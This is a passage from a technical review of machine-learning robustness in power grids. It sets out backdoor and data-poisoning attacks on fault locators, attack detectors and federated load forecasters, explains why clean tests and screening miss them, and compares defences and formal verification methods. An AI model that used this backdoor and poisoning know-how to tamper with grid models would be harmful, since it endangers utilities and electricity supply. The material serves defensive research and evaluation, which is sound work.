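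The 30 percent level is probably far too high for accidental mislabelling. Takiddin and colleagues justify it by noting that existing detectors miss 10 to 31 percent of attacks. But that is a share of the attacks, and most readings are genuine. If 1 percent of readings were attacks and a detector missed 30 percent of them, only about 0.3 percent of the records labelled benign would be false. Even at the 10 percent level, the graph network lost only 1.8 points.

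A change of layout hurt the graph autoencoder more than mislabelling did. When trained on a single layout with no false records, it detected 91.7 percent of attacks on other layouts, 7.4 percentage points less than when trained on seven layouts. A utility with limited time might therefore gain more from training on more layouts than from correcting a few old labels.

### Which part of the design helps?

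Takiddin and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole design: training without labelled attacks, the grid's layout, the memory and a mechanism that gives more weight to informative moments. They did not test the design with each part removed in turn, so the cause of the gain is uncertain.

Training without labelled attacks can't be enough by itself, because the autoencoder without the layout also trains that way and lost 9.9 points. Using the layout can't be enough either, because the graph network uses it and lost 8.9 points. Combining the two seems to matter, though the graph network also lacks a memory, which may explain part of the difference.

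The problem was harder for the autoencoder in one respect, because its training data contained no correctly labelled attacks to offset the mislabelled ones. The graph network's training data did include correctly labelled attacks, which outnumbered the mislabelled ones by more than three to one even at the highest level.

However, the test attacks were not entirely new to the detector, because the same six methods had produced the mislabelled records in its training data. Takiddin and colleagues also chose the network's settings partly by its detection rate on validation data, which requires labelled attacks. The claim that the detector needs only benign data therefore applies to fitting its weights, but not to choosing its settings. The experiment also doesn't test an attacker who picks training records to harm this particular detector as much as possible.

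In a further test, the mislabelled records were adversarial examples made with gradient methods. Adversarial training uses the same kind of examples with correct labels, which can strengthen a detector, but here the wrong labels weakened detection. At the 30 percent level, the graph network's detection rate fell to 83.9 percent and the graph autoencoder's to 96.3 percent, both lower than with ordinary mislabelled attacks.

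### A backdoor in a fault locator

Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, tested backdoors in models that identify which line has a fault. They simulated 1,642 cases on a 68-bus grid, with 86 possible fault locations and a normal condition. The attacker could alter some training records and their labels, within constraints based on power flow laws and equipment limits.

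With 10 percent of the training records altered, all three models tested selected the attacker's preferred line in more than 98.4 percent of test cases containing the hidden pattern. Accuracy on clean cases hardly changed for two of the models.

| Model | Loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.04 |
| Convolutional network | 1.81 |
| Support vector machine (a simpler classifier) | 9.31 |

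Bai and colleagues tested no defences and do not report whether a state estimator's checks would have passed the altered records. Counting the labels might have revealed the tampering. If the classes were about equal in size, each had around 15 training records, and moving about 131 altered records into one class would make it nearly ten times as large as the others. The count would then show one line failing far more often than in the repair logs. An attacker who altered fewer records would be harder to catch this way.

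### Why clean tests miss it

A clean test contains no hidden pattern, so it never activates the backdoor. The small loss of accuracy is also hard to recognise, because a utility whose archive is contaminated has no untampered model for comparison. In the fault-location test set of about 328 cases, a loss of 1.81 points is about six cases, which could easily come from ordinary variation between training runs. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports a similar result for a fault detector on a 123-bus network, which was 84 percent accurate on clean data, compared with 87 percent for an untampered model.

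If the test data come from the same archive, an engineer who picks the model with the higher score may pick one with a backdoor. Suppose 10 percent of both the training and the test records contain the pattern and a false label. A model without the backdoor that is right on 95 percent of clean records would be marked wrong on nearly all the altered ones and score about 85.5 percent. A model with the backdoor would match the false labels and score about 95 percent.

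Adversarial training does not reliably fix tampered training data. If the attacker's pattern lies outside the perturbation set, the search never tries it. Even if it lies inside, the altered training records still carry the wrong answer, so training partly reinforces the error the attacker planted.

### Protecting the archive

| Defence | What it does | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
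| Data provenance | Records where each value and label came from and who has changed it | Tampering after storage | Accepts a reading that was false when the meter sent it |
| Screening before retraining | Looks for unusual records or labels | Crude errors and sudden changes | Misses false records that look ordinary |
| Robust statistics | Limits the influence of records that fit badly | A minority of extreme values | Can discard rare genuine events |
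| Ensembles | Train several models on separate data and compare their answers | Contamination confined to one source | Each model has less data |

Checking where the data came from is the best first step because it can work even when false data look normal. In the fault-location study, the attacker had to change labels as well as measurements. If each label came from the repair crew's report and nobody could alter it without leaving a trace, the attacker would have to falsify the report too. Important labels still need a second source, because a signed record shows who supplied a value but not whether it is correct.

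Screening is worthwhile for finding broken meters, duplicated records and implausible label counts, but it is weaker against careful tampering. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at identifying poisoned data for a grid forecaster, while the forecaster's error on clean inputs stayed near normal. To detect gradual contamination, a utility needs to compare new data with an older, protected reference, such as forecasts from an old model that receives no updates.

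As described earlier, robust statistics helped load forecasters when a minority of the historical values were extreme. But a backdoor record needn't be extreme, and real heatwaves or rare faults may also produce extreme values. Before dropping extreme records, a utility should compare them with weather data or repair logs.

An ensemble can limit the damage from one bad source. If nine models train on separate parts of the archive and vote seven to two for the right answer, an attacker would have to change three votes to reverse the result, which means corrupting at least three parts. Dividing the data by substation or by month would help confine the damage, while dividing them at random would spread it to every model. The method also needs plenty of data. If the fault-location training set were split into nine parts, each would have fewer than two records per class.

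### When utilities train a model together

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which combines them. This keeps customers' data private, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the records behind an update.

In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) tested federated learning on forecasts of buildings' demand and solar output. Poisoned training data raised the shared model's error by up to 131 percent, and backdoors raised local errors by up to 48 percent. Changes from a network trained to do harm had more effect than random changes.

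Backdoors were especially hard to detect because they affected only certain hours. If an attack raised the error by 50 percent for two hours a day, the daily average would rise by only about 4 percent, assuming similar errors at all hours before the attack.

The attacks did the most damage in small groups. With plain averaging, one participant in a group of four controls a quarter of each update, while one in a group of 20 controls a twentieth. Sievers and colleagues tried larger groups, weighted averaging, further training on each building's own data, and all three together. These defences substantially reduced the harm and in some cases made forecasts more accurate than before the attack. Further local training only helps if the building's own data are sound.

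A server can also use robust statistics to combine the updates. Suppose three honest utilities propose changes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to one weight and a fourth proposes −60. The average is −14.25, but a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, gives 0.95. However extreme the fourth value is, it can move the trimmed mean by at most 0.05 from the honest average of 1.0. But an attacker who pushed in the same direction in every round could still build up a larger error.

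In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) combined a trimmed mean with weights based on how well each participant's detector performs. They report that, in a simulation of four microgrids, the error in the combined update was 98.6 percent smaller than with plain averaging.

This is weak evidence of protection against a careful attacker. The malicious updates differed from honest ones by 22 to 131 times the normal size of an update, so a simple limit on size would have caught them. The paper measures the error in the update but not how many attacks the resulting detector would miss. The participants also report their own performance scores, so a malicious one could claim a high score. The method's stated guarantee holds only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are malicious, so in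 a group of four it doesn't cover even one.

The benefit of sharing may also be small. On the 118-bus system, federated learning raised average recall from 54.6 to 55.3 percent, but it also raised false alarms from 8.8 to 14.2 percent. It helped more when a model was used on a microgrid outside its training data, where recall fell by 1.6 points instead of 5.4. A utility with enough data of its own might reasonably decide that the gain does not justify relying on other participants' data.

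Smart meters have little computing power for elaborate checks. *Trustworthy distributed load forecasting* proposes combining only one randomly chosen layer of the network in each round, so a malicious update can affect only that layer. Under four poisoning attacks, forecast errors were 19 to 35 percent lower than with plain averaging. Without an attack, the average error was about 5 percent higher, at 0.08 kilowatt-hours instead of 0.076. Another option is to train without a central server, and *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting* found that models trained this way resisted attacks significantly better on demand data from three US utility areas.

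Many defences for shared training need a trusted starting point. *GShield* (2025) learns what normal updates look like during an initial period that it assumes is free of attacks. If an attacker is already present, the attacker's false updates become part of what it learns as normal. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025) object that other defences often require a central test set, which participants may be unable to provide. Their method, *FedNIA*, instead sends random noise through each participant's model and looks for unusual internal responses.

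Honest participants can also look unusual. A region with many electric heaters will send different updates from one with many air conditioners, and a filter that removes outliers may discard the only data about a cold spell. *A Robust and Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Learning Framework with Knowledge Distillation* (Zuo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists such regional differences and security weaknesses among the main obstacles to shared load forecasting. Grouping similar regions would make a false update easier to notice, but smaller groups would give each malicious participant more influence.

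## How can a claim of robustness be tested or proved?

A claim of robustness is a claim about the worst error that any permitted change to the inputs can cause. Attacks can show that this error is at least a certain size, but they can't set an upper limit on it. If a search finds a change that moves a load forecast by 26 megawatts, the worst error is 26 megawatts or more. Verification can set an upper limit. For example, it might prove that no permitted change moves the forecast by more than 40 megawatts, in which case the worst error lies between 26 and 40 megawatts.

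### How much a failed attack shows

Random testing is the weakest evidence of robustness because it can miss rare failures that an attacker can search for directly. If a network fails in one-millionth of its input range, a test on 5,000 random cases has about a 0.5 percent chance of including a failure. A gradient search is much better than random testing, but it can stop at a change that is worse than similar changes without being the worst possible.

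In one grid experiment, an attack's failure was almost always a reliable sign of robustness. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, trained a network to predict whether generators stay in step after a large disturbance, using a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid. They took 1,000 random operating points and let generator outputs and loads vary by up to 5 percent. A gradient attack changed the network's answer at 634 points. A verifier proved that no permitted change could alter the answer at 362 of the other 366 points, and left four undecided.

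A failed attack therefore almost always meant that the network was robust here, but only the proofs could establish that. Gradient searches are far less reliable on other networks, as they were on the image defences based on random padding. The 634 changed answers are also not all mistakes, because a 5 percent change in every generator and load can make a stable grid unstable, and the network is then right to change its answer.

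### A test procedure

Most of the weak results described so far come from a few avoidable testing mistakes. A utility or reviewer could ask for the following steps to avoid them.

1. Write down the attacker's limits before training: which inputs the attacker can change, by how much, with what knowledge and in how much time. Then test beyond those limits too, because they are guesses.
2. Split the data by time. Train on the earliest months, choose settings on later ones, and use the last months once, for the final test. Shuffled data inflated Hoque and colleagues' scores, and Tang and colleagues chose their settings on the test year.
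3. Keep whole types of attack and whole grid layouts out of training. With six types of attack, this means training six detectors, each without one type, and testing each on the type it has never met. The worst of the six results matters more than the average.
4. Attack the finished model. Attacks calculated against an earlier version don't count, and the attacker should know about every part of the defence, including alarm thresholds and any random step.
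5. Keep only attacks that someone could carry out. False measurements should satisfy the power-flow equations and pass the residual test, and false traffic should consist of real packets.
6. Check the attack itself. It should do more harm when it may change more inputs, make larger changes or search for longer, and with no limits at all it should nearly always succeed. Li and colleagues' search failed this check.
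7. Report what the defence costs on ordinary days: the error on clean data, the false alarms and the expense of running the grid.

The sixth step takes little effort and is probably the one testers skip most often. A search that does worse when it has more freedom is missing harmful changes, so any robustness measured with it is too high.

Operating cost needs a separate calculation because percentage error alone doesn't determine it. A forecast that is slightly too low at the evening peak can cost more than one that is far too high at night. The fairest test is to run the defended and undefended forecasts through the same scheduling program and compare fuel costs and load shedding on days with and without attacks. Chen and colleagues ran their undefended forecasts through a program of this kind.

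### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

Research papers often treat a false-alarm rate of 1 percent as low. But a detector that makes a decision every 4 seconds makes 21,600 a day, so a 1 percent rate means 216 false alarms a day, or about one every seven minutes.

Suppose a grid suffers one attack a year, lasting ten minutes, and the detector flags 90 percent of the readings during it. The detector would raise 135 true alarms a year and about 78,800 false ones. Only about one alarm in 585 would be real, so operators would stop checking alarms long before the attack came.

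At 151,200 decisions a week, limiting false alarms to one a week requires a rate of about 0.0007 percent, and measuring a rate that low takes a long test. When a test of n independent cases produces no false alarms, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 151,200 therefore takes about 454,000 normal readings, or three weeks of data, without a false alarm. In practice the test must be longer, because neighbouring readings are not independent and three weeks leave out most of the year's weather. A test set of 5,000 normal records is too small to support a claim about false alarms in a control room, even if the model raises none on it.

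### A proof small enough to check by hand

Verification methods differ in how closely they follow the network's arithmetic. A network with two inputs shows the difference. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output here is the distance between the two inputs. Suppose an engineer wants proof that the output never exceeds 0.3.

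Interval arithmetic, the quickest method, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU gives at most 0.2. The second also gives at most 0.2, so the sum is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.3, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same inputs and so cannot both be 0.2 at once.

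Mixed-integer programming keeps that fact. It gives each ReLU a variable r that can only be 0 or 1. If v is the number going into the ReLU, known to lie between v_min and v_max, four conditions describe its output z exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ v_max · r, z ≤ v − v_min(1 − r)

The conditions force z to equal v when r is 1 and to equal zero when r is 0. The network becomes a set of linear conditions plus yes-or-no choices, and a solver can search for the largest output. In the example, one ReLU is on only when the other is off, so the output is either x₁ − x₂ or x₂ − x₁. Its maximum is 0.2, so the exact method certifies the limit of 0.3, which interval arithmetic fails to do.

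This method can be slow because every ReLU adds a yes-or-no choice, so a network with 150 of them has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the work can still grow very fast as the number of ReLUs increases. Xu and Teng's search for the most damaging set of blocked weather inputs relies on the same kind of calculation.

### Bound propagation and splitting

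Bound propagation lies between these two methods. Instead of two numbers, it places a straight line above each ReLU and another below it, then carries the lines back to the inputs. For a number v between −0.2 and 0.2, the upper line is 0.5v + 0.1. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The low-compute method finds the exact answer here only by luck, because the inputs cancel. If the output were ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same lines would add up to x₁ − 0.3, which can reach 0.3, although the true maximum is still 0.2.

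A verifier can close the gap by splitting the problem into cases, with each ReLU either on or off, and bounding each case separately. The second network's output is 2x₁ − 1 when both ReLUs are on, x₁ + x₂ − 1 or x₁ − x₂ when only one is on, and zero when both are off. None of these exceeds 0.2.

| Method | Bound for the first network | Bound for the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.4 |
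| Straight-line bounds | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Straight-line bounds with splitting | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The program α,β-CROWN, which most recent grid studies use, combines these ideas. It starts with straight-line bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits the problem into cases only where the result is still unclear. Graphics processors can handle many of these cases at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the program as a general tool for bounding nonlinear functions and applies it to several control tasks.

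A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown". This result is not evidence of a fault, because the limit may hold even when the bounds are too loose to prove it.

### Verified security classifiers

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) describe their paper, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, as the first work to verify neural networks for power systems. Their networks classify operating points as safe or unsafe, where "safe" mainly means that the grid would stay within its limits if any one line on a given list failed. Simulation can also classify them, but on a 14-bus grid it took 0.22 seconds per operating point, compared with 0.00007 seconds for the network.

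They used mixed-integer programming to look for the smallest change to the operating point that would flip each of the network's answers. They then ran the conventional calculation on any altered operating point they found. If the grid had become unsafe, the network was right to change its answer, so only the remaining cases count as adversarial examples. The table gives the results for the networks with 80 percent of their weights set to zero.

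| Grid | Inputs | ReLUs | Accuracy on test data | Test points with an adversarial example within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| 14 buses, including stability after small disturbances | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 162 buses, linear model | 17 | 400 | 99.4% | Under 1% |
| 162 buses, AC model with uncertain wind and demand | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 31.6% |

The last network is fragile. Even changes of 0.1 percent produced adversarial examples for 4.2 percent of its test points, in addition to the 9.5 percent it already got wrong.

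The 14-bus result is less impressive than it looks because only 15 of the 1,500 test points are safe. A classifier that labelled every point "unsafe" would be right 99 percent of the time, and no attack could change its output. Robustness figures need the same care as accuracy when one class is rare. This network recognised 12 of the 15 safe points.

Removing weights made the proofs practical. On the 9-bus grid, it cut the average time per proof from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. On the 162-bus grid with the linear model, the solver produced no answer in 50 minutes for the full neural network but took 22 seconds for the reduced one.

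### What the certificate covers

A robustness certificate covers only the set of perturbations it was proved for. A proof that no change of up to 5 percent in any reading alters a detector's answer does not cover a larger, consistent injection that changes two readings by 30 megawatts. A proof for one grid layout may also stop holding once operators switch a line.

The set of inputs can also be too large if it includes physically impossible operating points, so a proof needs physical conditions just as an attack does. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis asked how much wind power the 9-bus grid could take before their networks would classify every operating point as unsafe. The true figure is 92.5 percent of the wind farm's capacity. The verifier first returned 97.4 and 99.1 percent for the two networks, because its solutions were operating points where one generator would have had to absorb all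 the wind power. After they added the condition that generation must match demand within that generator's limits, the results fell to 90.3 and 89.0 percent.

A certificate can guarantee that a network gives a wrong answer. The conventional calculation showed that the 9-bus grid stays safe as the inputs increase from zero load and generation until they reach 31.7 percent of their ranges. The reduced network was guaranteed to classify a slightly larger region as safe, so the proof covered some points that are in fact unsafe. Verification shows what a network will output, but checking whether that output is correct still requires a comparison with the grid.

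Nor can any method certify that a detector catches every physically consistent injection, because of the information limit described earlier.

### Retraining on the failures

Adversarial examples found during verification can also be used for training. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found 1,152 of them around the 8,500 training points for the 9-bus system, added them to the training data and retrained the neural network.

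| Measure on test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Points with an adversarial example within 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Points with an adversarial example within 10% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

(The paper prints 1 percent for both sizes of change, but its earlier figures show that the fall from 2.9 to 0.9 percent belongs to 10 percent.)

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here accuracy rose, probably because of how the altered points were labeled. Ordinary adversarial training assumes that altering an input doesn't change its correct label. In this experiment, the conventional calculation gave every altered point a correct label, so the network learned where the real boundary is. This is possible only where a trusted simulation can supply the labels. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search, because it didn't include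 a comparison network trained with 1,152 extra points picked near the boundary by simpler means.

Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, compared ways of choosing training data, using a model of a proposed wind-power hub in the North Sea. Their network predicts how quickly oscillations die out, and operators need to know when this damping falls below 3 percent. Only 0.7 percent of the test points lay close to that limit. One method used proofs to rule out regions where a half-trained network's answer was certain, then drew 200 new training points from the rest. The proofs ruled out only about 40 to 50 percent of the input space. Picking points where the half-trained network predicted damping near the limit gave a more accurate model in that region. Proofs may therefore not be worth the effort for choosing training data, and their main use is to check the finished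 network.

### Larger grids

*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) compares α,β-CROWN with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on a 300-bus grid. The test uses a neural network with 1,000 ReLUs that sets generator outputs based on the loads. It checks whether any combination of loads within 25 percent of normal would make those outputs exceed one of 68 generator limits.

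Checking 68 limits one at a time would be slow, so they were combined into a single check. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so a few extra layers can calculate the smallest remaining margin across all the generators. If that margin never falls below zero, every limit holds.

| Generator limits, compared with the real ones | Result | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
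| 80% | Violation found | 43 s | 6.0 s |
| 100% | Violation found | 35 s | 5.7 s |
| 110% | Violation found | 39 s | 5.6 s |
| 120% | Proved safe by α,β-CROWN | Unfinished after 1 hour | 18 s |

The paper's main result is speed, but a utility that made its own table would judge its network by the third column. At the generators' real limits, the network fails for some combination of loads. The proof succeeds only if every generator's maximum output is assumed to be 20 percent higher than it is. The test lets each load vary independently, so the failing combination may never occur on a real grid.

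Proofs that involve line flows are harder because the verifier must account for the power-flow equations as well as the neural network. Chevalier and colleagues found a way to include these equations but tested it only on a four-bus grid. An exact solver showed that all six versions of the problem were safe, but their faster method, without splitting, could prove only two of them safe.

### Certificates in stability control

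Su and Zhao's verifier is fast enough to use during operation. The gradient attack took 0.008 seconds on average and the proofs about 0.5 seconds. Running the attack first settled most cases immediately, so the overall average was 0.196 seconds. The results for changes of up to 5 percent follow.

| Result | Share of operating points |
|---|---|
| Attack changed the answer | 63.4% |
| Proved unchanged by straight-line bounds | 29.7% |
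| Proved unchanged after splitting | 6.5% |
| Unknown | 0.4% |

For a single operating point, the verifier can also measure how much change the answer can withstand. In one case, it proved that the answer holds for changes of up to 6 percent, and the attack succeeded at 7 percent, so the limit lies between the two.

The team then used the certificates to choose generator outputs that would keep the grid stable after a fault. They allowed for errors of up to 20 percent in renewable output, 8 percent in conventional generation and 10 percent in demand. The cheapest plan was stable under the forecast conditions, but two of a few hundred random simulations within those ranges were unstable. The program therefore raised the required safety margin until the verifier could prove the network's answer. After seven rounds, the new plan shifted about 26 megawatts from one generator to another and raised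 the cost by 0.1 percent, from $19,036 to $19,058.

Every robustness study should report this kind of operating cost, which is very low here. But the certificate applies to the network, which classifies 99.15 percent of cases correctly, and not to the physical grid. A plan could pass the proof and still be unstable if the network misplaces the stability boundary. The low cost also depends on a nearby generator in this grid that could take over at almost the same price.

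### Training a network to be provable

Adversarial training lowers the worst error that a search can find, which may be smaller than the true worst error. A more recent approach instead lowers an upper bound on the true worst error. If training brings that bound below a given limit, the true worst error is also below the limit.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied this to neural networks that choose the cheapest safe operating point under the full AC equations. They tested it on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, letting each load vary from 60 to 100 percent of its normal value. The perturbation set is therefore the whole range of demand the neural network should handle, rather than a small region around each example.

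The training program calculates quick linear bounds on the worst violation of each limit and adds them to the loss. It uses the ordinary loss for the first 50 passes through the data, then adds the bounds on voltages and currents. It adds the bounds on generator output only after 300 passes, because they depend on the other bounds and would be too loose earlier. Halfway through training, the program removes half of the weights. After training, the full verifier tests one limit after another, halving the range each time, until it closes in on the worst violation or runs out of time. If time runs out, the result is still a valid upper bound.

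Two network designs gave different kinds of assurance. One predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow program, so supply matches demand exactly. But the verifier can't analyze that program, so the proofs cover only limits at the generators. Training on the bounds cut the worst violations of generator output limits by at least 55 percent. It also reduced the worst generator voltage violation to at most 0.1 of the nominal voltage, and to zero on the 118-bus grid.

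The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, which lets the verifier check every operating limit. It ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the first design. But its predictions don't exactly balance supply and demand at each bus, so the design that is easier to prove safe is less physically accurate.

Giraud and colleagues write that they "successfully verify all operational constraints". This means that they proved an upper bound on each violation, and several of those bounds are above zero. A generator voltage that exceeds its limit by 10 percent of nominal would be serious on a real grid. Still, a proven bound is more useful than the worst result in 5,000 test cases, because an engineer can use it to decide how much margin to leave or when to fall back on the conventional solver.

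None of these grid studies verifies a load forecaster, a fault detector or a false-data detector. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis explain how to extend their method to networks that predict a number. Current tools should easily be able to verify forecasters as small as Xu and Teng's.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs depend on a network's internal structure. Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Hoque and colleagues tried, needs only its answers. For a choice between two classes, the majority answer provably stays the same under any change whose length is less than

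σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the software estimates it from samples. Suppose σ is 2 megawatts and all 100 noisy copies get the answer "normal". With 99.9 percent confidence, p is at least 0.933, and the certified length is 2 × 1.5 = 3 megawatts. If 10,000 copies all get that answer, p is at least 0.9993 and the length is 6.4 megawatts. Sampling can never give complete certainty, as Su and Zhao object, but the user can make the remaining doubt as small as they like. On a grid, that doubt is probably a smaller problem than the certified length itself.

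A change of 1 megawatt on each of 186 meters has a length of 13.6 megawatts, more than twice the larger certificate. The attack on the three-bus triangle, which adds 30 megawatts to two readings, has a length of 42 megawatts. Certifying against this attack with 10,000 copies would require noise of about 13 megawatts on every meter. One of the true flows is only 20 megawatts, so noise that large would hide much of the information the detector needs.

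Speed is a smaller obstacle. A network that takes 0.07 milliseconds per input, like the one for the 14-bus grid, needs 0.7 seconds to process 10,000 copies one after another. That is short enough to finish between two readings in a control centre but far too slow for a protection relay. Smoothing suits models that exact methods can't handle, such as very large networks, when the attacker can make only small changes.

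### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act, the most specific law on the subject, lists as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity (Annex III). Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they must also guard against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Systems that keep learning in use, such as forecasting models that update themselves, need safeguards against biased outputs feeding back into later inputs.

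The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't prescribe adversarial training, verification or any other method. It also doesn't cover every model used in a grid. Under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so an intrusion detector would normally not count as one. Whether a load forecaster counts depends on whether its failure would endanger people or property. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

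In the United States, use of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary. Its terms for an attacker's timing, goals and knowledge, introduced earlier, suit the first step of the procedure above. According to the taxonomy, the main defences against altered inputs are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, and making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy.

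The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them, CIP-012, requires control centres to protect the real-time data they exchange from unauthorised disclosure and modification. This makes false data harder to insert, but the standard doesn't cover how a learned model must behave if false data arrive anyway. A utility that meets CIP-012 would still have to set its own robustness tests.
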